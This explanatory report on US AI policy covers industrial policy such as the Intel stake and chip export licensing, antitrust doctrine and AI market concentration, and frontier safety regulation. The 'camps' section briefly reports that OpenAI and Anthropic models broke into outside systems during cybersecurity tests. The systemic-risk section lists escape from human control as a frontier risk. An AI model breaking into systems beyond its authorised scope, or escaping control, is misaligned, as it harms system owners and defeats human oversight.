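# Industrial policy, antitrust and safety regulation in the US debate over AI

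## What is the US argument over AI policy about?

AI policy in the United States has three conflicting aims. Policymakers want to build a national industry strong enough to stay ahead of China's, keep a few companies from controlling the market, and protect against severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small group of companies known as frontier labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, builds these models.

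Industrial policy serves the first aim. It is government action to build up a chosen industry through money, permits, purchases, ownership stakes or trade rules. Antitrust, the US law against agreements, mergers and conduct that suppress competition, serves the second. Safety regulation serves the third, and its tools are newer and less settled. They include government tests of models before release, reporting duties for developers and, in some proposals, a power to stop a release.

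Licensing the release of AI models shows how the aims of industrial policy, antitrust and safety regulation conflict. Suppose a federal office had to approve every frontier model before anyone could sell it or give it away. Examiners might then discover that a model helps people make biological weapons in time for its developer to fix the problem. This matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But the review takes time, and a Chinese lab outside the system would not wait for it. The review may also hurt competition, because tests and lawyers cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, which can spread the cost over far more customers. The size of these effects depends on how the review is designed. A two-week review would hardly slow anyone, while a year-long one could put a start-up out of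 business.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft from Senate negotiators that would give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft also includes preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law on the subject. This looks like a trade in which developers would face a stricter federal regulator but fewer state regulators, so even a strict safety bill can offer the industry some benefit.

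### Two meanings of systemic risk

Systemic risk is the risk that harm will spread from one company or product to a whole economy or society. In AI policy the phrase has two meanings, and arguments go wrong when people switch between them.

The older meaning of systemic risk comes from finance. IADI's *Systemic Risk*, a glossary entry from the International Association of Deposit Insurers, gives the standard definition, which is a disruption to financial services, caused by damage to all or part of the financial system, that could seriously hurt the real economy. Central Banking's *Multilaterals define systemic importance* traces that definition to a report that the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies wrote for the G20 governments. *Systemic Risk and the Financial System*, a book chapter, distinguishes a "domino" model, in which, roughly, one firm's failure can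 bring down the next, from a "tsunami" model, in which one shock can hit many firms together. For AI, the domino might be a lab that cannot repay its data center debt, and the tsunami might be an error in one model that hundreds of banks use.

The newer meaning concerns what the models can do. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, ties systemic risk to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The harm can be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. The usual examples in the US debate are large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and escape from human control.

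Financial systemic risk includes an AI lab going bankrupt and causing its lenders to fail, while frontier risk includes a lab releasing a dangerous model. A lab can pose either risk without the other, and the remedies differ. Testing a model for hacking ability, for example, doesn't measure its developer's debts. One event could still involve both risks, for instance if attackers used a frontier model to shut down a payment network.

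### The antitrust rules

Congress passed the core antitrust laws in 1890 and 1914. It wrote them in general terms and left the courts to decide case by case which practices break them, according to an older guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Three provisions matter most for AI.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as unreasonable in themselves, or illegal "per se". The standard example is price fixing between competitors. Once a plaintiff proves a plain price-fixing agreement, the companies cannot defend themselves by showing that the prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", examining how much market power the companies have and how the agreement affects competition.

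Antitrust law is the background to the dispute over whether frontier AI labs may agree to slow down together. Rivals may often cooperate lawfully, and the FTC considers many joint ventures and standard-setting groups good for competition. But in its guidance on price fixing, the FTC calls an agreement to restrict output "just as illegal as direct price fixing", and it lists capacity and research plans among the topics that may draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them. The FTC can challenge such an agreement even when its purpose is political. In one example from the guidance, it challenged an agreement among oil importers to stop selling lubricants in Puerto Rico, which was meant to pressure the legislature into repealing an environmental fee.

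Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits monopolization, even by a company acting alone. A plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60% and high barriers to entry. The plaintiff must also show that the company shut out rivals by some means other than a better product or business sense. A lab that won most of the market because customers preferred its model would not violate Section 2.

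Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers and acquisitions whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition". Since the test is what a deal may do, the government can act before any harm occurs. The agencies start from market concentration, the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market. They measure it by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. In the Congressional Research Service's example, four companies with shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 give

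30² + 30² + 30² + 10² = 2,800.

If the smallest company merged with one of the others, the shares would become 40, 30 and 30 and the index would rise to 3,400. Under the Department of Justice and FTC's 2023 *Merger Guidelines*, a merger is presumed illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This merger would meet both conditions, though the companies could try to rebut the presumption. The guidelines also cover partial ownership, which matters in AI because large technology companies have often bought stakes in labs instead of whole labs.

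### Who decides

The president can act fastest, but the results may not last. An executive order directs federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it on the first day in office. Donald Trump did that to Joe Biden's main AI order, according to *Eyes on AI*, a review of the two administrations by the law firm White & Case. A president can also bargain with companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

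Congress can write rules that outlast a president, and its members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In November, Democrats won both chambers, which gives them power over investigations, spending and nominations as well as legislation (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They still cannot legislate alone. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and the morning after the election Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56. Trump can also veto bills (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

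The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The FTC can act against the same conduct under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition". State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and private parties may collect three times their losses. A federal promise not to prosecute would therefore only partly protect companies.

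The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their developers' consent. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. Similar arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic date back to 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

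States pass their own AI laws. In a framework sent to Congress in March, the White House (2026) asked for a law that would stop states from regulating AI development. States would still keep their zoning powers over data centers, their general laws against fraud and control over their own purchases of AI.

Courts decide what the antitrust statutes mean, and they can overturn an agency's actions. In 2024 the FTC issued a rule banning most noncompete agreements, which bar workers from joining a competitor, but a federal court struck it down nationwide. An agency that tried to regulate AI under an old, general statute would run a similar risk.

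### The camps

For most of the time since January 2025, the White House has sided with those who put speed first. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 set a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The case for speed is partly that early rules are guesses about a technology that is still changing, and a bad guess may lose the US a lead that is hard to win back. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chair of the FTC, warned that regulation could "strangle this nascent technology in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. The administration's preference for speed has limits, though, as it was reportedly considering pre-clearance of new models in May 2026.

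Antimonopoly advocates worry first about private power. Many of them think it is dangerous for a few companies to control a basic technology, even if prices stay low, and they deny that America needs domestic giants to compete abroad. Biden's competition order likewise called for answering foreign monopolies with more competition. When Trump rescinded it in August 2025, Axios reported that the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar predicted higher prices and less innovation. Antimonopoly advocates have more influence in politics than in court, because judges today look mainly at economic welfare. The Congressional Research Service finds that broader social and political goals have little effect on case outcomes.

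Supporters of frontier safety rules gained ground in July 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* collected the proposals that followed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body with industry funding and federal oversight. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that their proposed rules would cover, which is a reason to check whom the details favor, though it doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

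China hawks judge a policy by how it affects the rivalry with Beijing. They favor tight controls on advanced chips and worry about distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. They gained a new argument when Kimi K3, a Chinese model with weights that anyone could download, reached frontier-level performance. Amodei also belongs partly to this camp. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also invokes American leadership, but he wants the United States to back its own open models.

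Populists on the left and right distrust AI companies for different reasons. The left's complaints are about data centers, prices and the political influence of the rich. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the midterm results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). The right often complains about censorship. Trump's Justice Department argued in a 2025 case that antitrust law protects competition between viewpoints. Gail Slater, then head of its Antitrust Division, applied the idea to AI, arguing that if people had several systems to choose from, no single company would decide what they read.

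Party labels predict these positions poorly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, together wrote a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group attacked it as too weak. In January 2025, Ferguson and a fellow Republican voted to approve an FTC staff report on AI partnerships prepared under Biden. They dissented from the report's speculation about the future, but they too wanted the agency to keep "Big Tech incumbents" from controlling AI innovators. Republicans also fought among themselves over mergers. A former adviser to Biden's FTC chair said their antitrust agenda had gone from "pro-enforcement populism to a corrupt free-for-all".

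The companies are also hard to sort into camps. Google signed Huang's letter in support of open models within weeks of Hassabis's proposal to test models before release. OpenAI signed the letter too, although it sells closed models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition on slowing down.

### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
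| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden orders developers of very large models to report to the government | White & Case |
| 14 January 2025 | Biden orders agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centers | White & Case |
| 17 January 2025 | FTC staff report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs | White & Case |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order | White & Case |
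| 23 January 2025 | Trump makes AI "dominance" federal policy | White & Case |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | White & Case |
| August 2025 | Trump rescinds Biden's order on competition | Axios |
| 24 November 2025 | Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal program for AI in science | White & Case |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws | White House |
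| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces testing agreements with three more companies | NIST |
| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan propose a three-year preemption | Roll Call |
| 28 July 2026 | Lab employees petition for tools to slow development | Axios |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators draft a power to block unsafe models | Stan |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord | Mascellino |
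| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win the House and the Senate | Franzen |
| Early December 2026 | The White House says the six companies will hire outside auditors by the end of the year | Stan |

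## How does the US government promote AI as a strategic industry?

The White House set out its program in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends more than 90 federal actions under three headings: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The plan is not a law and provides no funding, so its effect depends on the orders, contracts and deals that followed. Some of those go well beyond what Americans usually mean by industrial policy. For example, the federal government now owns part of a chipmaker and has claimed a share of another company's sales to China.

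### Land, power and science

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers. A project can qualify if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if it will add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, about what 80,000 homes use. The order relies mainly on categorical exclusions, which are findings that a type of project does too little environmental harm to need a detailed federal review. Trump also told agencies to offer land. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. Biden had ordered a similar leasing program in January 2025 but tied it to clean power, and Trump revoked it.

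Electricity is the harder problem, because a large data center usually needs a connection to a regional grid. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, to write rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts. These measures cost the Treasury little. The costs are more likely to fall on neighbors, and on other customers if utilities spread the price of new lines across everyone's bills. Federal permits also don't override local zoning, so a county can still refuse a data center. Trump has responded to the opposition mostly with words. In September 2026 he promised that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", and said that places refusing data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs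 more data centers* (2026).

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 to apply AI to science. The Energy Department's national laboratories hold decades of experimental data and some of the world's fastest computers. The department is supposed to join these into one platform, train scientific models on the data and let AI agents help plan and run experiments. Trump gave it 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money, but in December 2025 the department announced just over $320 million in related funding, along with agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

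### Selling abroad and buying at home

Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Companies form consortia to offer foreign buyers a full package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department picks which packages the government will back, and these can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The thinking is that a country that builds its hospitals and tax offices on American systems will find it costly to switch to Chinese ones.

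The administration expanded the program in February 2026, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). It announced new financing from the Export-Import Bank and other agencies, a fund at the World Bank, and Peace Corps volunteers to help people use the systems, but gave no amounts. The champions in its new National Champions Initiative are other countries' leading AI companies, which Commerce will include in the American packages so that buyers can feel they are building up their own industry.

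Federal agencies also promote AI by buying it, though the early sums were small. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to agencies for $1, and Google offered its own for 47 cents. The companies are charging so little to get agencies used to their products and to gain the government's endorsement.

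As a large customer, the government can also harm its suppliers. In early 2026, after Anthropic pushed for limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that can cut a supplier off from defense work. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* cites both that move and the purchase of Intel shares as cases in which Trump intervened in a company on national security grounds.

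### The Intel stake

Trump turned Intel's grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which Congress passed to support domestic chip plants, into a government purchase of shares. Intel was the only major company making advanced chips at scale inside the United States, as Fortune (2025) noted, but by the summer of 2025 it was struggling. It had missed the shift to smartphones and then fallen behind Nvidia in AI chips. PBS put its losses at nearly $19 billion in 2024 and another $3.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

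The announcement by Intel gives the terms. The government agreed to buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.87 billion.

The government paid for its stake in Intel without new money from Congress, using about $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make trusted chips for the military. The government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry, the business that manufactures chips. In exchange, the government dropped its rights to take back, or share in the profits from, $2.2 billion in grants it had paid out.

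Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued the government's Intel stake at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026, when the shares closed at a record $140.94. By 6 November the price had fallen to $56.28, which reduced the stake to about $24 billion and the paper gain to about $15.5 billion. Trump said in July that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months", but even at the June record the gain was about $52 billion.

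How good a deal this was for Intel's shareholders depends on whether the company would have received the grants anyway. If so, they gave up a tenth of the company for nothing. Trump more or less said this, posting that the country had paid nothing for shares he valued at $11 billion. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has sued on that theory, alleging that the board "caved to the government's extortion". If Intel might have failed to meet the conditions of its grants, getting the cash at once was worth something. Intel's lawyers argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the money.

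Court documents from the case make the government's investment in Intel look unusual. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays WIRED's account of them. Earlier in August 2025, Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over ties to China. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences", which he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's goodwill could help Intel, for example in winning customers. According to the minutes, the board found the proposed terms unattractive, but it approved the deal two days later. A federal judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

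### Chip controls, and payment for licenses

Unlike the other instruments in this section, export controls work by stopping sales. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The requirement covers chips made in Taiwan with American technology, so Nvidia cannot avoid it by shipping from there. The aim is to keep China short of computing power, the input that is easiest to count and hardest to copy. But the controls also reduce sales for Nvidia, an American company. When Commerce extended the requirement in April 2025 to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, the company wrote off $4.5 billion.

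The administration soon changed its mind. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licenses for the H20. Under terms that emerged in August, Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the chips they sold in China, an arrangement Fortune (2025) called a commission.

Lawyers raised two main objections to the 15% cut of revenue. The first was that the Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court unanimously applied that clause to a harbor charge on exporters, because the charge rose with the value of the cargo instead of the cost of the services that ships used. A 15% cut of revenue has the same flaw. The second objection was that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bans fees for processing an export license. The government could have replied that the companies agreed to pay, or that chips from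 Taiwan are not exports from any state. Courts had little chance to rule on these arguments, because the companies best placed to sue wanted the licenses.

One can also object on policy grounds that if a chip would help the Chinese military, a payment to the Treasury doesn't make it safer to sell, and if it wouldn't, there was no security reason to require a license. The best answer is probably that some chips fall between these two cases, and a charge slows their sale without ending it.

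In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received a 25% cut. This time the administration found a firmer legal basis for collecting its share. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, and Commerce required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. The government can therefore collect the money as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. Commerce agreed to consider license applications case by case and capped Nvidia's sales of a chip to China at half of that chip's US sales.

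These deals raised almost no money at first. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales had come to about $50 million in the quarter. A 15% share of that would be $7.5 million. Large Chinese orders had not arrived, partly for geopolitical reasons. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that the US government had approved small numbers of H200s for Chinese customers, but that Nvidia had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

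### Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Officials had already discussed putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, which is an investment fund that a government owns, or in Trump Accounts, the new savings accounts for children, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Trump Accounts may hold only broad US stock index funds, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025), so Congress would have to change the law before a child's account could hold OpenAI shares directly.

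Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants the public to own far more. On 18 June he introduced a bill that would give the public 50% ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock (Roll Call, 2026). Sanders would use the fund to pay dividends to the public and to finance education, health care and housing. His office put the fund's value at $7 trillion and the yearly dividend at $1,000 for every American. For about 340 million people, that comes to $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. The fund would have to raise this money from company dividends or by selling shares.

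In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had talked with officials about giving the government 5% of its shares. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. OpenAI hoped that other labs would give similar amounts, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that any had agreed, and cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake.

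As far as public reporting shows, no AI lab has handed over any shares. The talks with OpenAI were preliminary, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that the government used the CHIPS Act to take its stake in Intel, whereas a deal with the AI labs would probably need an act of Congress. The September White House accord did not cover ownership. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and even after the midterms it would face a filibuster and a veto.

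### The case for promotion and the case against

The standard economic argument for promoting an industry is that it creates spillovers, benefits that a company produces but cannot charge for. A chip plant trains engineers who later work elsewhere, and a discovery at a national laboratory may be useful to hundreds of companies. Private investors ignore those gains, so they invest too little. This argument is good for the Genesis Mission, decent for chip plants and much weaker for data centers, which companies were already racing to build with their own money. Where slow permits are the obstacle, the sensible remedy is to speed them up, and a subsidy would mostly pay companies to do what they already planned.

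Security of supply is the best argument for the Intel deal. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a war or blockade there could cut off American hospitals and weapons makers as well as AI labs. No single customer has reason to pay extra for a spare domestic factory that everyone would need in a crisis. But this argument justifies paying for factories, which the earlier grants already did, with conditions. The share purchase gave the public part of the profits but weakened the government's control over whether Intel built the plants.

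Advocates of promotion also point to China, which heavily subsidizes its chip and AI companies. They argue that American firms should not have to compete alone against a state. They are right about the subsidies, but the US government still has to decide which companies to support and how.

Opponents reply first that governments are bad at picking winners. Intel's share price is weak evidence against them. Arm and Marvell, two other chip companies, also hit records in June and then lost more than half their value, according to Phillips, so much of Intel's rise looks like general enthusiasm for AI. Intel's business has improved as well, with data center revenue up 78% in its latest quarter. The main test of the policy is whether the country will make more advanced chips than it would have under the old grants, which share prices don't measure.

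The worry about political favor is better supported. Shapiro's remark about customers implied that a company could gain or lose business depending on its standing with the president, which gives rivals reason to worry. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud network io.net, told Axios that a public stake would give one lab "a government stamp of approval" while others struggled to get chips. Sherman's employer competes for some of the same customers, but his concern is valid regardless. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, who stood to gain from good relations with Washington, also called OpenAI's offer a "political move".

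### Would an owner regulate less strictly?

A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money when it blocks that company's product. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) illustrated the sums involved with a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. A regulator who delays a model over a biological weapons risk might then face objections from the Treasury as well as from the developer.

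The new incentive is smaller than it may seem, though, because the government already profits from every successful company through taxes. Of each $100 in taxable profit, the federal corporate tax takes $21. A 5% owner has a claim on 5% of the remaining $79, or about $4. A stake would mainly give the government a reason to favor particular companies. Tax revenue rises whichever company wins, while a shareholder in OpenAI does better if OpenAI beats its rivals. Share prices also react within minutes, so officials would see the same day how much a strict decision had reduced the value of the government's stake. A fund with equal stakes in all the leading labs would remove the reason to favor one of them, but the government would still have a financial interest in the industry as a whole.

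There is little direct evidence from AI on whether giving the government a financial interest in a company leads to lighter regulation. Tom's Hardware reported that Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only days before news of the 5% offer. The delay explains why OpenAI might want a friendlier regulator, but it cannot show whether a stake would have had that effect, since the government did not hold one. The chip licenses are more direct evidence, because officials relaxed a security rule and collected money for it. But they had promised the licenses in July 2025, before the 15% terms became public, so they may have added the payment to a decision they had already made.

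Older research on public utilities gives the charge more support. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how public and private operators complied with US clean air and drinking water laws. The public operators broke the rules more often and were less likely to pay a penalty when they did. Local governments wholly owned most of them, and local governments can lobby regulators and pay fines with taxpayers' money. A passive stake of 5% or 10% ties a government to a company much less closely, so these results give reason for concern but can't predict how regulators would treat such a company.

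Supporters of public ownership answer that an owner can also give orders. Whether the government could do so depends on the terms of its shares, because it can acquire a right to profits and a say in the company's decisions separately.

| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Say over the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intel, 2025 | 9.9% of shares | No board seat; votes with the board on most matters |
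| U.S. Steel, 2025 | None | Veto over some decisions |
| OpenAI's idea, 2026 | 5% of shares | Not settled |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | 50% of shares | Half of the voting shares |

The government got its "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop production at a plant in Illinois. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company that Trump would use the veto that comes with the golden share. The share therefore gives the government real influence over the company, without a share of the profits that might tempt it to be lenient. A golden share in a frontier lab could in principle include a veto over releasing a dangerous model.

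That episode also shows the weakness of relying on ownership for safety. Lutnick intervened by phone to save jobs, without a published standard that another company could consult or a court could review. A later president could use the same veto to rush a release. The reply hardly applies to the Intel shares because they come with so little control, and the same would be true of a 5% stake in OpenAI on similar terms. Sanders's plan would give the public enough votes to restrain a lab, but it would also make every household's yearly payment depend on how well the AI companies do.

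## How concentrated is the AI industry, and what have antitrust enforcers done?

In the AI industry, chipmakers supply cloud companies, which rent computing power to the labs that train models. Thousands of other businesses build applications on those models. One company dominates chips and three lead in cloud computing, while at least five labs compete to build the most advanced models. Federal antitrust officials have studied these companies and opened several inquiries, but they have rarely gone to court over AI.

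### Market shares by layer

Nvidia dominates the sale of AI chips, but its exact share depends on how the market is defined. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips, though customers can only rent time on them through each company's cloud, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Nvidia's share is therefore larger if the market includes only chips that companies sell to each other than if it includes all AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chips.

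Ownership of that computing power is becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The data leave out some owners, so the percentages are rough.

Market-share figures are better for cloud computing as a whole. Amazon had 28% of the world market in the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft 21% and Google 14%, a total of 63%, according to Synergy Research data in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives their combined share as 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The two totals may use different definitions of the market, so the difference is not good evidence that the three companies are gaining share. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, Amazon's share fell by two percentage points and Google's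 rose by two.

Shares of the model market are harder to measure, so officials mostly count the labs. A lab can lead among business customers but trail among consumers, and many people use a model inside another product without choosing it.

The application layer has tens of thousands of start-ups, but much of the AI that people use comes inside older products, whose markets can be very concentrated. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which Microsoft had 48% of the world market for office software and Google had 46%. Jonathan Barnett, a law professor who is skeptical of antitrust action in AI, uses these numbers to show that Microsoft lost a lead that once looked permanent. That's fair, but the two companies together had 94% of the market, and both are now putting their AI into their office software.

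### From one layer to the next

Nvidia's software shows how strength in one layer can spread to another. Many developers write AI programs with CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia's chips. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers were using it. A lab that moves to another company's chips may have to rework its code, so Nvidia can keep customers even when a rival offers a better chip for the price.

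A cloud company can also give its own models cheaper or earlier access to scarce chips, or bundle them with services that customers already need. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Slater, who left the Justice Department in early 2026, has since warned of a dominant cloud provider that "privileges its own AI products" in these ways.

Applications can also strengthen models. A popular search engine learns from what people search for, which improves its results and attracts more people. Slater called this a flywheel in a September 2025 speech, *Winning the Race in Artificial Intelligence Through Real Competition*, and expected it to matter even more in AI because labs have a limited supply of public data to train on. Google has all of these advantages, since it designs chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and shows their answers at the top of its search page.

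Many economists doubt that a monopolist gains much by taking over the next layer. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI service, and everything except the chips costs $40 to supply. If the other suppliers compete hard, they charge about $40, and a chip monopolist can already charge about $60. Buying one of those suppliers would not make customers willing to pay more than $100. On this reasoning, the monopolist expands only where it can do the work better or more cheaply, which benefits everyone. Barnett notes that antitrust scholars have generally limited the theory of "monopoly leverage" to particular circumstances.

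AI may provide those circumstances. The $100 argument assumes that the chip monopoly is safe, but a company in the next layer could threaten it. For example, a popular site for sharing models could make it easy to run them on any chip. Nvidia would then have a reason to own the site even if the site never made a profit, because owning it could keep customers from leaving.

### Are five labs enough?

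In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and that "we're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

One can test this remark with the agencies' index of squared market shares, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It runs from nearly zero, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Because of the squaring, a company with 40% of the market adds four times as much to the index as a company with 20%. Five labs of equal size give

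5 × 20² = 2,000.

That is already above the Merger Guidelines' threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. If two of the five merged, perhaps because a crash in AI investment had left one of them short of money, the index would be

40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800.

That is an increase of 800, eight times what the agencies need to presume a merger illegal in such a market.

Equal shares are also the most favorable assumption for Baasch. A market split 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% among five labs would score 2,750 before any merger. Even with equal shares, it takes six labs to score below 1,800. So the number of labs supports Baasch's conclusion only if "at least five" means six or more with substantial sales.

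Still, a high index is not a finding of harm, and a concentrated market breaks no law. The threshold is also partly a matter of judgment. From 2010 to 2023 the agencies set it at 2,500, and five equal labs would have fallen in the moderate range. Cloud computing shows how crude the measure can be. With Synergy's shares for the end of 2025, the top three companies contribute

28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421,

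and if nobody else had more than 5%, the rest would add at most 179. Cloud computing would then score about 1,600, well below five equal labs, even though officials worry more about the cloud. The calculation covers the whole world and every kind of cloud service, while a lab looking for tens of thousands of AI chips may have only a few possible suppliers.

Baasch's better argument was that labs keep overtaking one another. The index measures concentration at a single moment, but a lab with 40% of sales has little power over prices if its customers can switch to a better model next month. Ferguson, the FTC's chair, made a similar point in August 2026, citing almost weekly releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that Ferguson would not say whether four or five labs were enough, but that he thought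 the falling cost of building a competitive model was a good sign.

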